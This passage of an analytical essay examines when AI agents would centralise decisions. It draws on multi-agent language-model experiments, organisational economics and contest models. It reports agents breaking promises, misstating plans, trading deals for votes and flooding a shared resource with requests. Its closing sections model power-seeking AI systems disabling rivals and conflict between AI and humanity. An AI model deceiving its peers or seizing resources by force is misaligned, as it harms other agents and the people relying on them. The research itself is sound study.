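| Approval when only the smallest worthwhile number volunteered | 23% | 38% |
| Approval when all four volunteered | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option to organise | 10.6 | 14.1 |
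| Average contribution without it | 5.0 | 12.4 |

Most organisations were larger than the model predicts. Volunteers thought it more than 60% likely that all four would join, and they usually rejected an organisation that left someone out, even when they would have earned more by approving it, so the larger size was not the result of too many people volunteering by mistake. The option to organise doubled contributions when the return was 0.4, but at 0.65 the difference was too small to rule out chance.

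Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to concern for fairness, using a model in which a person's satisfaction falls by α times the average amount by which the others are ahead. In the five-agent example, a member of a three-agent organisation is 1 behind two of the four others, so its satisfaction is 1.2 − α/2. It rejects a three-agent organisation if its α is above 0.4, and a four-agent organisation only if its α is above 2.4. In the experiment, a person needed an α of 0.48 to reject a three-person organisation at the lower return and 2.23 at the higher one. This fits the finding that people accepted partial organisations more often at the higher return.

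Because the same four people met 20 times, a selfish player could also have rejected a partial organisation to pressure the holdout into joining next time. The experiment does not separate the two motives. Either would help a group of AI agents bring everyone under one authority, but only the selfish one could be expected of agents that care solely about their own payoffs.

### Whether language models choose to be policed

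In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven language-model agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between an institution whose members could reward and punish one another and one without sanctions. Each institution had its own pool, so agents outside the sanctioning institution could not benefit from its members' contributions. This removes the temptation to stay outside, which keeps the organisation small in the five-agent example.

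Llama 3.3 70B agents chose the sanctioning institution over 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. Reasoning ability alone does not explain the gap, since another reasoning model, o3-mini at its medium setting, always chose the institution but contributed only 11.1. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished.

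These models are now old, and the prompts gave them no goal, so their choices may reflect habit more than strategy. Newer models may also act out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents could contribute to a fund that protected them from a possible disaster. Four of the five models tested still contributed when the chance of disaster was zero and contributing could only lower their payoff. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 agents stayed level or rose over ten rounds, while people's declined. An authority may therefore seem to produce cooperation that would have happened anyway.

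### What a manager adds

The five-member groups whose elections were covered in the discussion of centres played a public-goods game of this kind. Seyedin and colleagues gave each agent 20 tokens per round and told it to maximise its own earnings. Each token contributed returned 0.32 to everyone. They then added communication, a mix of models, a manager, a salary for the manager, reduced oversight and elections, to compare behaviour with and without each one. A typical run lasted 20 rounds.

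The manager saw what each member contributed, while the others saw only the total. In each round the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each punishment token took 3 tokens from its target, and each reward token gave its target 3. A worker that withholds all 20 tokens gains 20 − 6.4 = 13.6, so a manager can cancel the gain by spending 5. The manager pays these 5 tokens itself, but it earns 6.4 more in every later round in which the worker contributes all 20. Punishment can therefore benefit a selfish manager, except in the last round, when there are no later contributions to gain.

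Without a manager or communication, groups made up of a single model behaved very differently. Seyedin and colleagues count an agent as cooperating in a round if it contributes anything, so a group can have a high cooperation rate even when its agents contribute modest amounts.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
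| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% with a manager that could punish. Qwen's rose to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. Qwen agents also kept breaking promises about how much they would contribute.

However, the groups with a manager could also talk, and talk alone had nearly the same effect on Grok. In a separate experiment without a manager, Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% in silence to 95% when agents could send messages. On this evidence, the manager accounts for about 5 points of Grok's increase. The results are also noisy, since silent groups played under the same rules in both experiments, but Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, and DeepSeek 64% and 97%.

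A cleaner comparison comes from groups that mixed five of the six models and could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 points lower in the five mixes that included Qwen, and only 0.5 points lower in the mix that did not. In a group of five, one member that never contributes lowers the rate by 20 points, so the manager's effect in the mixes with Qwen was about as large as getting one such member to contribute. Each mix had only two runs without a manager.

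The managers may have needed to do very little. In six further pairings, Seyedin and colleagues put a permanent manager running on one model over four workers running on another. Cooperation was above 90% in all six, and the results list no punishments or rewards. This is consistent with an authority that everyone obeys, but also with a group that reached agreement by talking.

### Leaders who cannot punish

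Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested leaders with no power to punish. Eight agents harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining stock was multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, and the game ended early if the stock ran out. From a full stock of 100, each agent could take about 6 units on average without depleting it. A leader proposed a policy, saw everyone's true harvest, reported on it and opened the group's discussion.

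Some groups had no leader and some had a permanent one. In others, four of the eight agents ran for election in every cycle and the other four voted. The prompts gave leaders and candidates one of four personalities: altruistic, prosocial (concerned with the whole group's result), individualistic, or competitive. These results are for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Group's total harvest | Cycles survived |
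|---|---|---|
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Elected, average of three sets of candidates | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Across all the models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders, but that figure averages over good and bad permanent leaders. In the table, groups with a permanent prosocial leader did much better than groups with elections. Elections helped mainly by keeping competitive candidates, who often received no votes, out of office.

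The comparison is weakened by differences in the agents' personalities. Half the agents in groups with elections had one of the four personalities, compared with one agent in groups with a permanent leader and none in groups without a leader. An altruist that loses an election still takes little for itself, which helps the resource last no matter who leads.

Even so, one permanent prosocial leader with no power to punish nearly doubled the harvest. A selfish agent in a single round would ignore such a leader, as it would ignore a mediator's advice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over several cycles it has more reason to comply, because a depleted resource yields nothing later and the leader's proposed limit gives the agents a number to coordinate on.

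### Who restrains the manager

The organisation that Kosfeld and colleagues describe follows a fixed rule and has no interests of its own, but a manager who is also a player can free-ride because nobody can punish it. In the game with managers, if four workers contribute everything and the manager contributes nothing, each worker gets 0.32 × 80 = 25.6 and the manager gets 45.6. All five would get 32 if the manager contributed too. The workers may tolerate the free-riding because they still get more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. They may also not know whom to blame, since they see only that the total is 20 tokens short.

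The threat to leave restrains a centre only if members can leave. These workers could not, so only openness and elections remained as possible checks on the manager. When Seyedin and colleagues hid punishments from everyone except the target, or did not tell the target who had punished it, some workers became less honest about their own contributions. When punishment was anonymous, the share of messages that misstated the sender's plans rose from 0% to 4.3% for Grok and from 0% to 2.4% for GPT-4o, but stayed at about 21% for Qwen. These changes are small, and they concern the workers' honesty more than the manager's conduct.

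Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens per round led agents to offer more private deals for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had never offered such deals without the salary, began to do so. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 decisions and Claude's from 20 to about 24, while GPT-4o made none. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace, so agents could not rely on them to become manager.

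### Whether re-election shows consent

Only groups that mixed models ever changed their manager, and Seyedin and colleagues conclude from this that diversity appears to be a requirement of good government. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the four changes of manager had fallen at random among all 75 elections, all four would have been in the 48 held by mixed groups about 16% of the time.

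The votes do not show unanimous support either, since they were spread over several candidates and the one with the most votes won. A manager can win by 2 to 1 to 1 to 1 with its own vote and one other, although three of the five voters wanted someone else. A run-off between the top two would show whether those three preferred the manager to its closest rival.

Some voters may have been content, since most groups were cooperating at a high rate. Others may have been indifferent, since without a salary the job brought no income and any punishment came out of the manager's own earnings. An experimenter could test whether votes express consent by installing a manager that visibly free-rides and seeing whether the group removes it. If copies of one model kept such a manager as readily as a good one, their votes would be evidence of a shared habit rather than approval.

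A leader does not stay in office just because the agents all run on the same model. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 agents running on the same small Llama model elected a planner each year to set their taxes. The agents had different occupations and views, and leadership changed almost every year. In a society of three, two agents kept electing each other while the third was about 25% worse off, so the leader had the consent of a majority but hardly of the whole group. Faulkner and colleagues also found that voters running on one model clearly distinguished between candidates with different policies. The managers that stayed in power may have done so because their rivals offered nothing different.

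Votes can also follow group labels that carry no information about merit. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents from several model families elect a leader, who needed at least 75% of the vote to win. No agent gained from having a leader of its own family. When agents could see one another's family names, they split into factions by family and took about 40% more rounds to decide. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, and disappeared when the agents saw no labels. Labels cannot explain the entrenched managers, whose voters usually saw only agent numbers. But because votes can follow labels, a change of leader is no better evidence of considered judgement than a re-election.

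Rotation, like choosing each manager by lottery, limits a manager's time in office without relying on the voters' judgement. In the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, agents earned only slightly less under rotation than under a permanent manager. Averaged over the six models, they earned 299 tokens above their starting balance when the job passed to a new agent every round, compared with 302 under a permanent manager and 295 under an elected one. But each group used a single model, so the next manager was a copy of the last and would probably use its power in the same way.

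## When scattered information or crowding favours separate decisions

Even a centre that wants exactly what the agents want can make worse decisions than they would separately, because it knows less about each agent's situation or has too much to examine. This problem is separate from the main danger discussed so far, that a centre may exploit the other agents. Agents that all need the same scarce resource have another reason to avoid a common choice.

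### How much a centre has to know

Suppose two agents set the price of one product in two countries. Each price should suit local demand, but a gap between the prices is harmful because resellers will buy in the cheaper country. Let d₁ and d₂ be the prices and θ₁ and θ₂ the prices that would suit local demand, all measured from the usual price. The agents share the goal of keeping this loss small:

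(d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + λ(d₁ − d₂)².

The number λ is the weight on matching. The local conditions θ₁ and θ₂ vary independently around 0 with variance σ², and each agent sees only its own. This is a simple case of the model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008).

If the agents decide separately and cannot talk, agent 1's best guess of the other price is 0. The part of the loss it can affect is then (d₁ − θ₁)² + λd₁², which is smallest at d₁ = θ₁/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, each agent moves its price halfway to what local demand suggests. Each price misses its local condition by λ/(1 + λ) of θ, which adds 2σ²λ²/(1 + λ)² to the average loss. The gap between the prices has variance 2σ²/(1 + λ)², which adds λ times that amount. The sum simplifies to

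2σ²λ/(1 + λ).

A centre that knew both conditions would keep the average of the two prices at the average of θ₁ and θ₂, and shrink the difference between the prices to (θ₁ − θ₂)/(1 + 2λ). Its average loss would be 2σ²λ/(1 + 2λ), which is always lower than the agents' loss.

Now suppose the centre knows only a fraction ρ of the variation in each condition. It handles that fraction perfectly and cannot respond to the rest, so it loses

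2σ²[ρλ/(1 + 2λ) + (1 − ρ)].

Setting this below the agents' loss and solving for ρ shows that the centre does better only if

ρ > (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)².

The centre must know more than 75% of the variation when λ = 1, and more than 44% when λ = 3. This threshold falls as matching becomes more important, because agents that cannot talk must make less use of what they know.

The agents might also talk to each other. If each learns a fraction r of the variation in the other's condition, they can handle that part as well as a fully informed centre would, and the centre's threshold rises to (1 + 2λ + rλ²)/(1 + λ)².

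| Weight on matching, λ | Share the centre must know if agents cannot talk | If each agent learns half of the other's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 44% | 72% |
| 10 | 17% | 59% |

When r and ρ are equal and below 1, separate decisions always do better, because each agent still knows its own condition in full. With a shared goal, a centre can therefore do better only if it is better informed than the agents would be by talking among themselves. Sometimes it is, as in Anthropic's test with scattered facts, where a single agent that had all the facts (ρ = 1) did better than groups that had to pool them.

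### When agents slant their reports

A centre usually learns about local conditions from the agents themselves, and agents that care more about their own results have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose λ = 3 and each agent cares only about its own country, which bears its own misfit and half of the loss from the gap. The price that best fits demand is 1 in country 1 and 0 in country 2. If both agents report truthfully, the centre sets prices of 0.57 and 0.43, and each country loses 0.21. If agent 1 instead reports 1.6 and the centre believes it, the prices are 0.91 and 0.69. Country 1's loss falls to 0.09, while country 2's rises to 0.55.

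A centre that expects agents to exaggerate cannot take their reports at face value. In the equilibrium that Alonso and colleagues study, each agent reveals only a range containing its condition. The ranges are wider for more unusual conditions, where agents have a stronger incentive to exaggerate.

Agents also exaggerate to each other when they decide separately. Agent 1 wants agent 2's price to be closer to its own, so it overstates how far it will move. Exaggeration to the centre and exaggeration between agents respond to λ in opposite ways. As matching becomes more important, the centre imposes more compromise, and the agents exaggerate more to counteract it. Agents that decide for themselves become more willing to adjust to each other, so they have less need to exaggerate.

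The table applies the model's formulas with σ² = 1. The agents are either selfish or slightly biased. Slightly biased agents give their own country 55% of the weight and the other country 45%.

| Agents | λ | Variation that agents don't learn about each other | Variation that the centre doesn't learn | Total loss, separate | Total loss, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly biased | 0.2 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.289 | 0.294 |
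| Slightly biased | 1 | 4% | 1.5% | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| Slightly biased | 3 | 3% | 2% | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Selfish | 0.2 | 23% | 3% | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| Selfish | 1 | 20% | 8% | 0.822 | 0.769 |
| Selfish | 3 | 17% | 11% | 1.066 | 0.984 |

The centre always learns more from the agents than they learn from each other, because its goal is closer to each agent's than the agents' goals are to one another. Separate decisions can still do better, because each agent uses everything it knows about its own country. Alonso and colleagues prove that they do better at every finite need to match (λ) above zero when the weight an agent puts on its own country is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61). The centre does better only if both this weight and the need to match are large enough.

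With slightly biased agents and λ = 3, separate decisions beat the centre by only about 0.3%, while the centre beats selfish agents by about 8%. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that a strong need for coordination requires a centre, but it hardly shows that a centre would do much harm when that need is strong. The paper's example of separate decisions is General Motors under Alfred Sloan, who in 1923 set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, but left the division managers' authority as it was.

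The result also assumes that nobody can bind the centre to a rule for using the reports, so the organisation can choose only who decides. If the centre could commit to a rule, it could choose one that made exaggeration pointless, and under standard assumptions centralising would then never be worse than deciding separately. AI agents might be able to make such a commitment by handing the decision to a program that all of them can read, like the mediators discussed earlier. An ordinary language-model manager interprets each report as it comes, so it is closer to the headquarters in the model, which is not bound to a rule.

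### Formal and real authority

A centre with the right to decide may still leave most decisions to others. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, an agent looks for a good project and proposes it to a centre, which may investigate the options too. If the centre learns enough, it picks the project it prefers. Otherwise the agent has real authority, because the centre approves its proposal rather than overrule it blindly and probably end up with something worse.

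Investigating more gives the centre more control, but it can also discourage the agent from looking. Suppose the centre's favourite project is worth 1 to it and the agent's favourite is worth 0.8 to it on average. The centre is informed with probability E. The agent gains 1 if it gets its own favourite, and finding it with probability e costs the agent e²/2. Its search pays off only when the centre is uninformed, so it chooses e = 1 − E. The centre's expected payoff, before any cost of investigating, is

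E + 0.8(1 − E)².

This is 0.8 if the centre never investigates, 0.7 if it is informed half the time, and 0.8 again if it is informed 75% of the time. Partial supervision can therefore be worse than none in this example, even if it is free.

The centre could restore some initiative by giving the agent the formal right to decide. If the centre is informed half the time and its favourite project is worth 0.8 to the agent, the agent's chance of finding a project rises from 50% to 60%. The centre's payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.68 because it can no longer overrule the agent. In other cases the centre gains more from the agent's extra initiative than it loses by giving up control.

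Formal authority also affects what agents reveal. If the centre can overrule an agent, the agent gains from helping the centre investigate only if it values the centre's preferred option enough. In the example, with the centre informed half the time, the agent shares what it knows if that option is worth more than 0.5 to it. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent with the right to decide always benefits from a better-informed centre, so it doesn't have this reason to withhold information.

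This complicates the count of constituencies. Suppose thirty agents each submit one proposal to a centre in a round, and the centre can examine only three and approves the rest unread. The centre is formally the only decision-maker, and the agents would obey if it overruled them, but in practice they make 27 of the 30 decisions. A large constituency may therefore be much less unified in its decisions than it appears.

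The argument about initiative may carry over less well to AI agents than the argument about overload. A language model that expects to be overruled won't obviously search less, unless its instructions or training make computing time count against its payoff. But overload applies to any centre, because the more proposals it has to read, the less time it has for each one.

### When the same choice hurts everyone

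In a crowding game, an option gets worse as more agents choose it. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the example of El Farol, a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full. Agents that reason alike do badly here because they all go to the bar when they expect it to be empty.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models on this game. In one version, four agents each decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could supply only two. They saw how many had made requests in recent rounds but could not communicate. If each agent tossed a coin, three or four would request a unit and overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds on average. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%.

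The comparison with coin tosses makes the agents look less sensible than they were. They were told to maximise their own payoff. An agent got 1 for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for staying away when there was not, and −1 otherwise. Against three coin-tossers, an agent would win half the time by requesting and only an eighth of the time by staying away, so it should always request. In the equilibrium where all four agents follow the same rule, each requests about 65% of the time and overload occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was close to this. The larger models overloaded the resource more often than self-interest would predict, but Mori and Johnson caution that their runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness they added.

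Those personalities had a large effect. Three agents sharing one unit overloaded it in 89% of rounds when all were told to be optimistic, 81% when all were told to expect recent patterns to continue, and 25% when all were told to be cautious. Random requests at a rate matched to the supply would have overloaded it in 26% of rounds.

The study's title also refers to "'Lord of the Flies' tribalism". The tribes are three groups of agents, 154 in total, that a statistical method sorted by behaviour. Their members never communicated or took sides. About half of the agents asked for a unit in 85% of rounds and seldom got one. A quarter asked in only 20% of rounds and went an average of 73.5 rounds in a row without a unit. The remaining quarter asked in about 59% of rounds and did best.

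Anthropic saw a more extreme case when it had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent has a reason to make requests more often than the others, and copies of the same model tend to discover this at the same time.

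Crowding is a problem when all the agents make the same choice, but a single decision can give them different actions. A centre or a fixed rota could assign two of the four agents to each round, so that the resource is never overloaded and each agent gets a unit every second round. Coin tosses reduce crowding without coordination, but they still overload the resource in nearly a third of rounds and leave some of it unused in another third.

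Agents may also learn to take different roles without a central coordinator. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, each member of a group named a number, and the group tried to make the total match a hidden target. The agents could not talk and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents each add 5 when the total is too low, it rises by 50 and may overshoot. If they all then subtract 5, it falls back again. GPT-4.1 agents developed complementary roles when they were given different personas and prompted to think about what the others might do. Each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%.

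### Teams with and without a manager

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and someone combines their results at the end. Agents in decentralised teams exchange messages as peers, while those in centralised teams work through a manager. Hybrid teams have a manager but also allow contact between peers. Wang and colleagues cite the study as finding that coordination can bring large gains or large losses, depending on the task.

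*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, from March 2026, reports the largest comparison of these structures. It tested four arrangements. In the first, a coordinator assigned roles to all the other agents, which then worked at the same time. In the second, agents worked in a fixed order, and each chose its own role after seeing the finished work of those before it. In the third, agents announced their intended roles before choosing. In the fourth, all agents chose at once, with only a record of past roles to guide them. Another language model scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

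| Model and group size | Coordinator | One after another | Announcing roles first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 8 agents | 0.640 | 0.724 | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 agents | 0.767 | 0.875 | – | – |
| DeepSeek v3.2, 16 agents | 0.738 | 0.829 | – | – |
| GLM-5, 16 agents | 0.713 | 0.800 | – | – |

The groups of sixteen worked on plans with several dependent phases, such as moving a company to a new security system. The groups of eight also faced tasks in which departments had conflicting interests.

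The ranking fits the team model fairly well. A coordinator did better than agents that chose separately without seeing one another's current work, but worse than well-informed agents that chose separately. However, agents under the coordinator worked in parallel and could not see each other's results, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from who assigned the roles. Working in sequence also takes longer as the group grows.

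Letting agents choose their own roles did not help every model. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 did worse when agents chose, scoring 0.519 compared with 0.574 for fixed roles. But GLM-5 did better when its agents worked in sequence than when they worked under a coordinator, so a weaker model may need some structure even if it doesn't need a coordinator.

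The forum teams that Wang and colleagues studied did worse with a manager. In the managed teams of ten, one agent assigned the work and the others reported only to it. On all three tasks (the groundwater search, a machine-learning problem and the optimisation of a program for graphics chips), managed teams did worse than even the same number of agents working alone. In the groundwater search, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

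Separate decisions also help on these tasks because only the best result counts. On the machine-learning problem, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 such agents should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Combining all 100 agents into one team gives only one attempt. In the experiments, ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where both were tried.

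In Anthropic's experiment, a designated chief made little difference. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms had to form their own teams, some received a list of roles, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments the others were told to accept. All the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed code changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. In the terms of the team model, dividing the work this way lowered λ, because the agents' choices no longer had to match. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents shared files.

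None of these experiments is a good test of the case that most favours a central decision-maker, in which agents have strongly conflicting goals and mismatched decisions are very harmful. The agents were working towards a common result, and several of the tasks could be divided up.

### Whether cheaper communication favours the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather the knowledge it needed, because much of that knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection by turning more local knowledge into data that can be shared and by letting a centre process far more of that data. For example, a retailer's headquarters can learn from sales records what only a shopkeeper used to know.

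In their model, if local knowledge cannot be transferred, the total gain is higher when local managers control the assets that depend on it. If the knowledge can be transferred, central control produces a higher gain when the benefit of joint direction is large enough. For example, suppose a manager working alone can realise half of the value its effort adds when it works with headquarters. Central control is then certain to be better if joint direction multiplies the value of that effort by more than 2.5. This threshold is lower for managers that can achieve less alone.

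Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that a hub needs fewer connections. Thirty agents need 30 links to a hub, compared with 30 × 29 = 870 if each sends messages directly to every other. But a shared noticeboard also needs only 30 links, and it makes no decisions. A deciding centre reduces the amount of reading, because it can read the 30 reports once, whereas with a noticeboard each agent has to read the other 29 agents' reports.

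That saving may be important for AI agents. Anthropic points out that passing on context takes them about as much effort as acting on it, while people can spend a long time in meetings before they start work. Communication takes AI agents less effort than it takes people, but it still takes a lot compared with the agents' other work. A centre reduces the total amount of reading but concentrates the rest in one place, which is how the managers in the forum experiment became bottlenecks.

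Easier communication also helps agents inform one another. Suppose λ = 3 and σ² = 1. If the centre and the agents each learn half of what they don't observe directly, the loss is 1.18 with separate decisions and 1.43 with a centre. If both learn 90%, the losses are 0.92 and 0.97. In this case, better communication removes most of the centre's disadvantage but never makes its loss lower than that of separate decisions.

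To outperform separate decisions, the centre needs some other advantage, such as being able to take in more information than the agents could or to keep selfish agents from ignoring the harm they do one another. The managers in these experiments ran on the same model as their workers, so they had no greater capacity to read and reason. A manager with a much stronger model or a larger memory could do better, and would be a fairer test of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's second argument.

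## One agent imposing its choice by force

In most of the models so far, agents follow a decision because they gain by doing so. An agent can also impose its choice by disabling the others or taking resources they need. This can leave the losers worse off than they would be alone, because they cannot refuse.

### How contest models work

Economists model such a struggle as a contest, in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review this work. Its central tool is the contest success function, which converts the resources on each side into probabilities of victory. The most common version for two agents is

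p₁ = G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

Here p₁ is agent 1's chance of winning, and G₁ and G₂ are the resources that the agents commit to the fight, such as computing power. The number m sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. An agent that commits twice as much as its opponent wins 67% of the time if m = 1, 80% if m = 2 and 97% if m = 5. Other versions give an extra advantage to the attacker or, more often, the defender.

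Preparing for a fight is wasteful even when the sides are equally strong. Suppose two agents each have 2 units of computing power, m = 1, and the winner takes everything both produce. In equilibrium, each agent puts 1 unit into the fight and 1 into useful work, so each expects a payoff of 1. If neither had armed, each could have had 2.

A richer agent does not necessarily win more often. If agent 1 has 2.5 units and agent 2 has 1.5, each still commits 1 unit to the fight, so their chances of winning are equal. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It holds only if the gap in resources is not too large and both agents can arm at the same time.

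### Why agents fight when a settlement would cost less

Suppose two agents could fight over 100 hours of computing time. Agent 1 would win with probability 2/3, and each agent would lose the equivalent of 10 hours by fighting. Agent 1 then expects about 57 hours from a fight and agent 2 about 23, so both do better with any division that gives agent 1 between 57 and 77 hours. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that such a range exists whenever fighting itself causes losses, the sides do not enjoy taking risks, and they can divide the prize as they like. The stronger agent gets more because it could fight, but both keep a share and continue to decide separately, so force produces a single decision only if they fail to settle.

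One reason the agents may fail to agree is private information. If agent 1 believes it would win 80% of the time and agent 2 believes its own chance is 50%, agent 1 demands at least 70 hours and agent 2 at least 40, more than the 100 available. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from something that only one of them knows. Talking may not resolve it, because each agent gets a better deal by overstating its strength. An agent can also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. For example, if it reveals a security flaw it could exploit, its opponent can fix the flaw.

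Agents may also be unable to make binding promises. Suppose two agents share a machine for ten rounds, each worth 1. A fight reduces each agent's payoff by 1, and the winner gets all the remaining rounds. Agent 1 has a 90% chance of winning a fight now, but only a 50% chance from the second round on. If it attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If it waits, agent 2 can give it the whole first round, but will then accept no less than it could expect from a fight, which is 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 3.5. Agent 1 gets at most 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 by waiting, so it does better to attack.

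Agent 2's expected payoff from that attack is 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Both agents would gain if agent 2 could commit to taking only one of the ten rounds, but it would have no reason to keep this promise once it had caught up. A program that divided the rounds would solve the problem if neither agent could alter it.

With these numbers, agent 1 attacks only if at least seven rounds remain. A long future helped the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game cooperate, but here it makes fighting more attractive because the winner keeps its advantage for longer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that longer time horizons can lead to conflict.

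Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. Opponents can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent these failures. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that independently developed systems may have different standards of fairness. In the example with 100 hours, suppose both agents know the true odds, but agent 1 has committed to rejecting anything below 70 hours and agent 2 to rejecting anything below 40. Either demand could be met alone, but together they require 110 hours. The agents could negotiate over which standard to use, but each standard favours one of them, so the same problem returns. The article suggests that developers make their systems compatible in advance or build one joint system, which is a form of voluntary merger.

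*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2026) applies Fearon's model of conflict between states to conflict between AI systems and people. Goldstein expects both private information and commitment problems to be especially serious there, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can increase suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers states racing to build superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

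### A race between attack and defence

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine whether, after bargaining has failed, one power-seeking AI system would eliminate its rivals or several would survive. In their lag-attack-defence model, a front-runner prepares an attack while a rival that started later prepares a defence. The attack permanently disables the rival unless the defence is ready first.

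The model has four durations:

- **Takeoff time** is how long a new system needs before it can begin preparing an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time** is how far the rival is behind the front-runner.
- **Attack time** is how long the front-runner needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- **Defence time** is how long the rival needs to plan and set up its defence.

The front-runner is ready after takeoff time plus attack time. The rival is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so only the front-runner survives if

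attack time < lag time + defence time.

The rival's lag plus the time it needs to defend must therefore be less than the time the front-runner needs to attack. If attack and defence both take 10 days, a lag of one day is enough for the front-runner to win.

Nobody knows these durations in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed. Their two numerical cases are below, with standard deviations in brackets.

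| | Long lead, fast attack | Shorter lead, slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time | 60 (3) | 15 (3) |
| Attack time | 6 (1) | 30 (3) |
| Defence time | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Lag + defence − attack | 57 (3.3) | −12 (4.4) |
| Chance of a single survivor | nearly 1 | about 0.003 |

There is a single survivor when the value in the fourth row is above zero. In the first case, its average is 17 standard deviations above zero, so a single survivor is practically certain. In the second, the average is 2.75 standard deviations below zero, so the chance is about 0.3%. That chance is so low largely because the ranges are narrow. If all three standard deviations in the second case were three times as large, it would be about 18%.

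The simple model makes eight assumptions, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss what would change without them.

| Assumption | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|
| The front-runner cannot choose to defend, and the rival cannot choose to attack | Little change, because the front-runner usually still prefers to attack |
| Both act as soon as they can | The front-runner attacks only if its expected gain is large enough |
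| Both know which of them is ahead | Uncertainty makes defence more attractive |
| There are only two systems | More systems make defence more attractive |
| An attack succeeds exactly when the target has no finished defence | Relative strength matters, and so may the course of takeoff |
| There is only one round | Left for future research |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | The rival may defend because it sees an attack coming |
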